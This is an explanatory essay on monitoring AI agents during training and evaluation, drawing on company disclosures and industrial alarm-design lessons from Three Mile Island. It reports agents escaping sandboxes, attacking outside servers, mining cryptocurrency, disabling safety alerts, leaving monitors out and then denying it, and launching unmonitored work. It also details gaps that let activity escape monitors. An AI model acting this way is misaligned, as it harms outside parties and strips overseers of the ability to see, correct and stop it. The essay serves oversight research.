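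Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed it in under 0.01% of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the chain of thought. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had not, so even well-informed outsiders evidently couldn't tell from the finished models.

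Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. At an exposure rate of 8%, the chance that all 100 would show no problem is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. At 0.01%, the same inspection would find the problem only about 1% of the time. An automated check can cover far more cases by changing only the chain of thought in each record and testing whether the score changes. The score should stay the same, which is the kind of invariant TrainCheck looks for, and an alarm would lead an engineer straight to the faulty grader.

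### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and could better control what it wrote there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

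Much of OpenAI's concern about evasion comes from those adversarial tests, but the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower scores on the standard evaluations, where the model received no such instruction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the change "a substantial decrease".

The change in models' control over their reasoning was also large. Forkast, a trade news site, reports controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request will have difficulty disguising it.

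A comparison of two finished models doesn't identify the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes one candidate, a design called recurrent depth, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so part of its reasoning never appears in words. Korbak and colleagues had warned that such designs weaken the argument from necessity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers at the company said that the reporting caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the design.

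The decrease also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it takes this as a sign of better alignment. That may well be right, but if the flags depended on the chain of thought, a drop in the monitor's recall from 80% to 40% would also halve them even if behaviour hadn't changed. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to count misbehaviour without relying on the reasoning, for example by checking which files the agent changed and which computers it contacted.

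## Alibaba and OpenAI: alarms for agents that act during training

An agent can leave its plans out of its chain of thought, but its actions usually leave records on other machines. A firewall, for example, logs a connection to an outside computer regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand. At Alibaba, such a record gave the first warning that an agent was misbehaving during training. OpenAI has since built a monitoring system that uses a model's activations, reasoning and actions, and alerts people who can stop a run.

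### A firewall alert at Alibaba

Teams at Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an open agent for programming and other computer work. According to their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the agent made each attempt at a task, called an episode, in its own sandbox, where it could run commands and edit files. The software that manages the sandboxes can run tens of thousands of them at once and limits each one's network access.

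Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team says the first signal came from the security equipment that protects the company's ordinary operations, "not from training curves".

The engineers initially suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with the RL records and found that the strange traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, they saw the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

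Nobody had asked for this behaviour, and the tasks didn't require it. In the most striking case, the agent opened a channel to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the protection against incoming connections. It also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

Matching the times would have been weak evidence by itself. With thousands of sandboxes active, some agent is running code at almost any moment, so almost any firewall alert would coincide with one. But the comparison narrowed the search to specific episodes, and engineers could then confirm the cause from the logged actions. Both steps can be checked without knowing anything about the model's internals.

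The reward was not a reliable way to detect any of this, since it depended on whether the agent completed its task, and a mining program could run alongside without affecting that. A monitor of GPU use might also have missed the mining, because mining keeps a GPU busy.

The firewall detects only activity that crosses the network in a form its rules cover, so it would miss an agent that edited its tests or deleted files inside the sandbox. It also raised its alarm after the forbidden traffic had begun. An alarm at that point can still prevent something worse, but only if the engineers find the cause quickly, and here they first had to rule out an ordinary intrusion.

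The team later went through the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into harmful actions, broken limits and untrustworthy accounts of what the agent had done. It then built tasks to test and train agents on all three.

### An evaluation without monitors

OpenAI's agents caused more damage in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test rather than a training run. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's later disclosures, reports that agents running on an internal research model got past the controls of an environment that should have had no internet access. They coordinated through an improvised message board and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

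Fortune (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did.

OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, but it was not running them on these evaluations. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs (those that train its most advanced models) and internal use of such models, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools.

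OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses reward hacking and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way out. Better monitoring would not have removed these causes, but it could have shown that they were affecting the agents' behavior.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Each activity could resume once it met stricter security rules. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring in the meantime.

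### Four layers of review

The system starts with a quick, automatic check and applies slower, more resource-intensive ones to whatever looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, numbers these layers of checks from 0 to 3. The table summarises Diario TI's description of them.

| Layer | What it examines | What goes further |
|---|---|---|
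| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools | Cases that look suspicious |
| 2. Investigating agents | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in a sandbox | Cases that may need intervention |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, compared with network logs and other records | Alerts to people |

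When OpenAI described the system in August, the probes ran on every token the model produced. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts false alarms in return. A probe's score gives no reason for the alarm, but this matters much less when the score is used only to choose what to read next. Before a case reaches the people who respond, a reviewer model has judged it suspicious and an investigating agent has reconstructed it from the transcript.

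That arrangement does not help with cases the probe misses. Plain probes detected harmful requests better than labelled features did in Google DeepMind's test, but that test had labelled examples of the problem, and no such examples exist for misbehaviour that no model has yet shown. OpenAI is still studying whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends on the random 5%.

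By late October, the probes no longer screened frontier RL runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that these runs skip layer 0 and go straight to the reviewer model, as does internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Perhaps they flagged so much of this activity that screening it first saved little. In the runs where a mistake could do the most harm, OpenAI now relies first on a model that reads text and tool calls.

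The reviewer relies heavily on the chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. The later layers reduce that reliance. Layer 3 automatically compares a transcript with network logs, much as Alibaba's engineers did by hand. These logs record network activity regardless of what the agent writes.

Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that people may need to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it does no immediate harm. Both can check what an evaluation was for. This is essential in cybersecurity, where breaking into a practice computer may be what the task requires.

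In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with wide variation between activities. Monitoring would add a smaller percentage to a whole training run, because a run also has to update the model's parameters. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which generating the episodes took about 70% of the total resources used for RL. If that held at OpenAI, monitoring would add about 14% (0.20 × 0.70). TrainCheck and Flare slow training less, but neither has to judge what an agent was trying to do.

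### How many alerts reach a person

An invented example shows why OpenAI uses several layers. A run has a million episodes, of which 20 are serious. The first layer checks every episode, and the second checks only those the first has flagged. Each layer flags 90% of the serious episodes it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Serious episodes | Harmless episodes |
|---|---|---|
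| In the run | 20 | 999,980 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 18 | about 10,000 |
| Flagged by both stages | about 16 | about 100 |

With only one stage, people would have to check about 10,000 false alerts and 18 real ones. The second stage loses about two of the real alerts but removes 99% of the false ones, leaving 116 alerts, of which about one in seven is real. At half an hour each, these take 58 hours to check, compared with about 5,000 hours for the first stage's alerts.

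The calculation assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently, which matters mainly for false alarms. If both stages react to the same harmless feature, such as a practice exercise that resembles a real attack, the second stage may pass on half of the first stage's false alarms, and people would receive 5,000 false alerts instead of 100. The effect on serious episodes is small. Each stage would miss two of the 20 if it checked them all, so between 16 and 18 would still reach people, depending on how many misses the stages share.

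The serious episodes may not be independent either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, so all 20 may be repetitions of one trick. If the monitors either detect that trick every time or never do, there is an 81% chance that they flag all 20 episodes and a 19% chance that they flag none. If the 20 episodes were unrelated, the chance of missing all of them would be practically zero. A monitor that catches four-fifths of varied test cases could therefore miss every instance of a new behaviour in a training run.

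The random 5% sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss, which it can't do from the probes' alarms alone. In this example, the sample would send nearly 50,000 extra episodes to the second stage and produce about 500 more false alerts, though OpenAI's later layers would remove many of those alerts before anyone saw them. It would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding at least one of the two serious episodes that the first stage missed.

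The 90% and 1% are made up because OpenAI does not publish its detection rates. Diario TI reports only that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. That comparison is biased towards Sol because OpenAI wrote the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

### From an alert to a stopped run

OpenAI set two targets in August. An alert should go out within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up concerning activity. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

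The second rule puts the burden of proof on continuing, so doubt is enough to justify a pause. An engineer who sees an ambiguous alert does not have to persuade colleagues that an expensive run is in danger, as one who sees a falling attention spectrum would. The rule is affordable because a pause costs much less than a lost run, but frequent false alarms would make it expensive.

The time allowed for an alert starts when the system detects something, which may be well after the agent acts. NDTV Profit reports that in frontier RL runs the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent can do a great deal in one long turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an action could go unreviewed for 30 minutes,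 and the alert and the decision could take another 30 minutes each, so a run could continue for 90 minutes after the action without missing any target. By October, the highest-priority alerts usually arrived within 15 minutes, which would shorten this to about 75 minutes.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring coverage. In August, it required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. By the end of October, the system covered every RL run, evaluation and environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra, all internal use of Codex, and most work by models that OpenAI judged more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

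Even when an agent is monitored, a person may not respond to an alert. Diario TI reports that at OpenAI, only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people only during working hours, so one raised at six on a Friday evening could go unseen for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex use altogether, citing false alarms.

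An automatic stop would close that gap. At the end of October, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. K2-Horizon's monitor could restart a run by itself because its rule was simple and a mistaken restart did little harm. OpenAI's alerts depend on the judgement of several models, and a false alert could halt a much larger run. But a pause can be undone. A timer that starts after the alert is a reasonable compromise, since people get the first chance to decide, and the activity pauses only if they don't.

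When an episode triggers a monitor, OpenAI deliberately leaves its reward unchanged and keeps it in training. Lowering the reward could teach the model to hide its intentions, as Baker and colleagues found. Removing flagged episodes would have a similar but weaker effect, because the only bad episodes left to reinforce would be those the monitors had missed.

This makes a fast response more important. A slow response allows harm outside the sandbox. If the harmful action earned a high reward, training also keeps making the model more likely to repeat it until someone fixes the task or pauses the run.

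OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the number of flags across training steps and considers it when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. This turns thousands of individual judgements into a curve like those on an ordinary dashboard. Engineers can see from a rise where to look, but a fall is as ambiguous as Astra's lower number of flags, since OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors can miss misbehaviour.

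### The escape of 20 September

On Sunday, 20 September 2026, a model used a flaw in the network's configuration during a training run to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

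Someone was therefore looking at the case within about 18 minutes, while BLOOM's clipping bug took 10 days to discover.

The eighteen minutes covered only the time to a review, though, and the training run was still going when the review began. The prompt response also depended on the escape happening during frontier training, the only activity whose alerts can reach someone on a Sunday. Under the limits OpenAI described in October, the same alert from an evaluation might have waited until Monday.

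OpenAI then paused RL training of its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and that training resumed on 1 October. An alert about one agent thus led OpenAI to pause much more than that agent's training run. This makes sense if the weakness lay in shared infrastructure, because agents in other runs could have escaped the same way.

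The escape is good evidence that the monitors can catch a breach that their designers had not staged. It doesn't establish what share of escapes they catch, because an escape that no monitor noticed would not appear in OpenAI's account.

### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI also tested the new system on the incident that had prompted it, by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour with the current monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene well before the agents reached outside services.

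Thirty hours is a generous margin. Even if the alert had come after five hours, ten times later than it did, people would have had more than a day to act. The result is plausible because agents that leave a sandbox and attack other computers have to take many suspicious actions, and a monitor needs to detect only one of them.

But a replay made in hindsight is an easy test. The engineers knew the recording contained a serious incident, and they had spent weeks improving the monitors because of that incident. OpenAI also uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors, so this recording may have influenced the design of the system it was later used to test. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published.

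Hindsight makes the replay an even weaker test of the response than of the detection. The replay can show when the system would have sent an alert, but not whether someone would have read it, believed it and found the right activity to stop. The July agents were taking an evaluation, and OpenAI now limits alerts outside frontier training to working hours. If that limit applies to such evaluations, an alert on a Friday evening could have waited 63 hours, twice the warning time in the replay.

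The 30-minute result also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every half hour would have done just as well. A more demanding test would finalize the monitors first, then have outsiders choose the incidents and mix them with many ordinary episodes. The September escape partly meets this standard because nobody chose it in advance, but it is only one case.

### What outside testers found

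Outsiders did test an earlier version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get round OpenAI's internal monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August. They examined the system as it stood up to 21 July, before the expansion, and reported several ways for activity to escape review, which Diario TI summarises:

- About 10% of the Codex activity that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, because the system didn't check the points where an agent summarised its earlier work.
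- The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone review indefinitely.
- Two settings that an agent's own software could change switched off monitoring for new agents.

In each of these cases, much as in July, the relevant text never reached the monitor, so it made no difference how well a model could recognise misbehaviour. An engineer with no knowledge of neural networks could find such faults by comparing a list of everything the agents had done with everything the monitors had received.

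METR and Redwood described the exercise as a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from their summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR said in its first notice that all were fixed, but corrected this on 29 October. The testers did not assess the later changes, so their findings are better evidence of where such systems tend to fail than of how well the current one works.

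Anthropic has disclosed similar weaknesses. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares the companies' published accounts. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. A separate monitor searches the training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor.

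Anthropic reviewed some of its internal activity only by sampling 0.2% of transcripts, or one in 500. That activity included cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real systems without authorisation. At that rate, an incident that left signs in ten transcripts would have only a 2% chance of appearing in the sample, and it would have to leave signs in about 350 to have a 50% chance. OpenAI's 5% sample, which supplements the probes, would include at least one of ten such transcripts about 40% of the time.

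A sample that small can still estimate how often a common problem occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. Reviewing transcripts after the event is useful because it may reveal a break-in that nobody had noticed, but it happens too late to stop the agent.

In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found that changing one setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be reviewed, and that a bug left calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts) unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. Very basic manipulation also got past the monitors. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than strong safeguards. Those limits will provide less reassurance as the models improve.

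The companies have not published comparable figures for recall or false alarms, so the accuracy of their monitors can't be compared. OpenAI's disclosures describe a faster system with wider coverage, but they are more recent. Anthropic's report uses data up to 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### A safety case for each kind of work

OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of work and to automatically terminate any work that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers would have to argue that the monitoring is adequate before relying on it, rather than discover a gap after an incident.

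Two episodes involving OpenAI's coding agents show what such an argument has to cover. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work, not training. In the first, a researcher told an agent not to post messages in Slack, the company's chat service. The agent eventually took this to include automatic safety alerts and had a subagent empty the lists of people who received them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was notified.

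In the second episode, an agent moved some software to a new setup and left the monitor out, although another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for either episode. It plans to let the agents continue repeatedly from the same point and examine their activations to distinguish a misunderstanding from a tendency to evade monitoring.

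Neither episode received the highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and no automatic system stopped either agent. Yet switching off an alarm can be more serious than many of the actions it would report, because later actions then trigger no warning.

OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent remained under review itself but launched new work with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since updated a separate reviewer, which was already required for internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable the monitors.

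A safety case for monitoring would therefore need evidence that the detector is accurate, that it receives all the relevant activity, including whatever an agent launches, and that alerts reach someone with the authority to stop the work before harm occurs. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a training run with no route to the internet but far too long for an agent with access to the company's own network.

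A simple rule suits the first of these requirements better than a learned detector does. Software can check whether a running job has a monitor attached and terminate the job if it doesn't, without judging anyone's intentions. This is the same kind of check as TrainCheck's rule that copies of a layer must be equal. The evidence for accuracy is harder to produce. OpenAI intends to use automated auditors for part of it. These agents keep changing a task to find conditions under which a model misbehaves, so that engineers can see whether the safeguards would still detect and contain the misbehaviour.

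OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes monitoring as one of several protections, along with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. In October, the company had announced that it would isolate the training of its most advanced models from the internet. Better isolation gives a monitor more time, since an agent that has to get past several barriers leaves more evidence before it can do harm outside.

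The rule that terminates unmonitored work also needs protection, because an automatic check is dependable only if the agents it covers cannot rewrite it. In the second coding episode, the change replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

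## Three Mile Island: what control-room operators could and could not read

In OpenAI's escape of September 2026, someone was reviewing the alert within minutes while the run continued. Public accounts of AI training rarely describe what the person reviewing an alert saw, believed and tried next. The record of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, is much fuller because investigators questioned the operators and compared their memories with the plant's data.

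On 28 March 1979, the core of Three Mile Island's second reactor partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history. The accident caused no detectable harm to health. About two million people nearby received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

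### Two hours and 22 minutes

The reactor heated water that circulated under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water boiled a separate supply of water into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

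Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, the pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and within eight seconds control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. All of this was normal, but the relief valve then stuck open when it should have closed.

| Time since the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
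| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | A light suggests that it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | The pressuriser level is rising |
| 4½ minutes | The reactor is still losing water | An operator stops one emergency pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor system starts to boil | The pressuriser level rises further |
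| 11 minutes | Escaped water collects under the reactor | An alarm signals high water in the sump |
| 74 to 101 minutes | The main circulation pumps are moving steam as well as water | Operators switch them off because they are shaking |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Operators close a backup valve |

In the first 100 minutes, the system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. The loss averaged about 320 gallons a minute, more than three times what the throttled emergency pump was adding.

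### A light connected to the command

The light for the relief valve showed whether the valve was receiving the electric power that held it open. When the power went off, the light changed, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut, but it had stuck open.

The plant had installed this light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, so it couldn't detect the failure its designers had anticipated. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown the valve's actual position.

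Software for AI training can have the same flaw. A log may record that a program issued an alert even though nobody received it. This happened at OpenAI after a coding agent emptied the recipient lists. A test message that a person had to acknowledge would have revealed the failure.

The operators had another way to check the relief valve. Steam leaving it heated a drain pipe, and one plant procedure required them to close the backup valve if that pipe passed 130°F (54°C). Another listed 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the backup valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He recalled that a reading during the accident was around 230°F, and he attributed it to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Recorded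 temperatures reached 285°F.

His explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes, but leftover heat fades, and this pipe stayed hot. The fixed limit of 130°F no longer distinguished a leak from an open valve, much as *K2-Horizon*'s restart limit would have lost its meaning when a new mixture of text raised the normal loss. A rule about how quickly the pipe should cool would have been more useful.

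### When a full tank meant an emptying reactor

The pressuriser level reading was accurate, but it misled the operators more seriously than the light did. The reactor vessel was normally full of water, so the plant had no gauge for its water level. The NRC explains that the staff assumed the core was covered as long as the pressuriser held enough water.

That inference fails once the water in the reactor boils. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level in the tank rose while the total amount of water fell.

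The operators had also learned to avoid letting the pressuriser fill with water, because without a cushion of steam the pressure becomes hard to control and may damage the system. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the emergency flow, later testified that the rapid rise in the water level had made him think the pumps were adding too much water. Cutting the flow was the right response given what he believed about the gauge.

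Other readings contradicted that belief. The pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which points to a loss of water. George Kunder, a technical manager who arrived at 4:45, had never seen a high pressuriser level together with low pressure, and the operators had not met that combination in their simulator training.

Some engineers had raised concerns before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, an incident with several of the same features occurred at Davis-Besse, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A senior engineer at the company then warned, 13 months before the accident, that operators needed more precise instructions. In April 1978, the company received a report from an engineer at another utility, who asked how operators might respond to a rising water level and falling pressure. The company took nine months to reply and never passed the concern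 on to its customers. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times before the accident at plants with its reactors, and it had not told its customers.

Someone unfamiliar with the control room could have read the pressuriser gauge correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion. Understanding a signal includes knowing when it no longer means what it usually does. For a language model's chain of thought, one such case is when training penalises the model for what a monitor finds there.

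### More than a hundred alarms

Over 100 more alarms followed the first within minutes, and the panel could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other operator, said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because it gave the crew no useful information.

One shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit on the control panel. Two lights showed that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Eight minutes passed before operator Craig Faust opened the valves. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

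A printer logged the alarms in order, which should have helped the operators reconstruct what had happened. But it fell more than two and a half hours behind, which is longer than the relief valve was open, and at one point it jammed.

The flood of alarms and the misleading readings were separate problems. Showing only the ten most important alarms would not have corrected the valve light, which suggested that the valve was closed. The operators did look at that light, so a correct one might have prevented most of the damage even with a hundred alarms sounding.

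The harm done by the flood of alarms alone is harder to judge. The sump alarm at 4:11 was a clear sign of a leak, but it came while the crew was dealing with many other alarms. A colleague soon telephoned Frederick to report more than six feet of water in the sump, and the control-room computer confirmed it. Frederick still didn't connect the water with the valve. He recommended stopping the sump pumps to avoid moving possibly radioactive water out of the building. The crew's wrong belief about the water level in the reactor probably did more damage than the number of alarms.

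The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island objected that blaming operator error, as other investigations had, didn't address the fundamental causes of the accident, including what had confused the operators. It did agree that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Nobody has established who thought of closing the backup valve. A representative of the manufacturer asked about it on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and at another that the crew had run out of other ideas. In the first two accounts, the idea came from someone who had not spent two hours with the original diagnosis. Bringing in a second engineer after a fixed number of failed attempts would give a training team the same advantage, for example when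 a run keeps resuming from the same bad checkpoint.

### Limits on alarms

After the accident, the NRC required plants to review their control rooms, including how useful their alarms were. It also asked for a safety parameter display, which shows a small set of vital readings in one place. NRC's *Task I.D Control Room Design* records that the staff singled out this display as an improvement that should not be delayed.

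Oil refineries and chemical plants also had alarm floods. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. A British association of equipment users first published a guide to avoiding such floods, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and an American standard on the same problem, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009.

Both require that an alarm call for a timely response from the operator, and that the designers be able to state that response. An event that requires no action from the operator belongs in a log. ISA-18.2 recommends three or four levels of priority. With three levels, about 80% of alarms should be at the lowest, 15% in the middle and 5% at the top. If a third of all alarms had top priority, the label would no longer help an operator choose which to handle first.

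EEMUA 191 also gives benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle:

| Situation | Alarms per operator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, on average | Fewer than one in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | One in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | One in 2 minutes | Probably too demanding |
| | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
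| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Excessive |

Three Mile Island is in the last row. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when one operator receives about ten alarms in ten minutes.

These rates suit alarms that take a minute or two to handle. An engineer who needs half an hour to read an agent's transcript can handle at most 16 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If an alert arrived every ten minutes, the queue would grow by two for each one dismissed. A cap on alerts during AI training therefore has to be based on how long an investigation takes.

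The standards also suggest that grouping similar alarms would be a simple improvement for systems that raise many alarms for one fault. TrainCheck raised 100 alarms over one broken optimiser, and 76 of them were of just three kinds, so grouping would reduce those 76 to three lines.

### What false alarms do to people

Even when alarms are rare, people tend to ignore many of them if most are false. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. About 90% of the participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so those who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true responded to about a quarter. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

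People who match their response rate to the precision of the alarms can miss many real problems if they can't tell true alarms from false ones. The invented detector, for example, flagged 63 of a run's 70 real problems with a precision of 21%. An engineer who responded to a random 21% of its alarms would deal with about 13 of the 70 problems, so the detector and engineer together would have a recall of only 19%.

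If the alarm includes evidence that the engineer can check quickly, as TrainCheck's alarms do, the engineer need not respond at random. A probe's score alone lacks that evidence, so its false alarms are likely to take up more attention and reduce trust more. This is a practical reason to have an automatic reviewer check a probe's alarms before a person does, as OpenAI does in some of its monitoring.

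In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley had 32 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching its systems for faults, with an automatic aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the alarm is silent. False alarms reduced both and harmed overall performance more than misses, which seemed to reduce only reliance.

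The likely explanation is that people notice false alarms more and come to distrust the whole system, even though a detector that raises too many alarms should at least be trustworthy when it is silent. OpenAI responded similarly as an organisation when it switched off paging for its internal coding agent, citing false alarms.

Wickens and Dixon also reviewed 20 studies of imperfect aids in 2007 and found that an aid that was right less than about 70% of the time was worse than no aid. That figure would be misleading for a training run, because the detector above is right on 99.9% of steps, yet most of its alarms are false. The students also saw faults far more often than an engineer would and had less at stake, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

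### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Engineers know the temperature at which water boils at any given pressure, so a temperature gauge and a pressure gauge together show how close a reactor's water is to boiling. American plants added displays of that margin after the accident. A training run has few comparable limits. One is the theoretical limit on curvature, but checking it throughout a very large run takes too much computing.

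The rule that every alarm needs a defined response also depends on someone having listed the hazards. If a relief valve sticks open, the response is to close the backup valve. If a model's "toxic persona" feature rises, the best available response may be to run more tests. Applied strictly, the industrial standards would move such readings from the alarm panel to a log, where nobody would have to look at them. Sending them to a specialist on a fixed schedule would be better than paging an engineer at night or only logging them.

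The accident happened even though the physics was known. Engineers elsewhere understood the state the crew faced, but the crew's training had left it out. A developer can reduce the same risk by having its engineers practise on recordings of past failures, including failures at other companies.

A training run is usually much easier to stop safely than a reactor. Stopping the nuclear reaction at Three Mile Island did not make the plant safe, because radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as before, and the operators had to keep the core cool while they worked out what was wrong. A team that pauses a training run can usually take days to diagnose the problem and lose only computing time. But if an agent has already reached computers outside the run, pausing the run may not stop what the agent started there.

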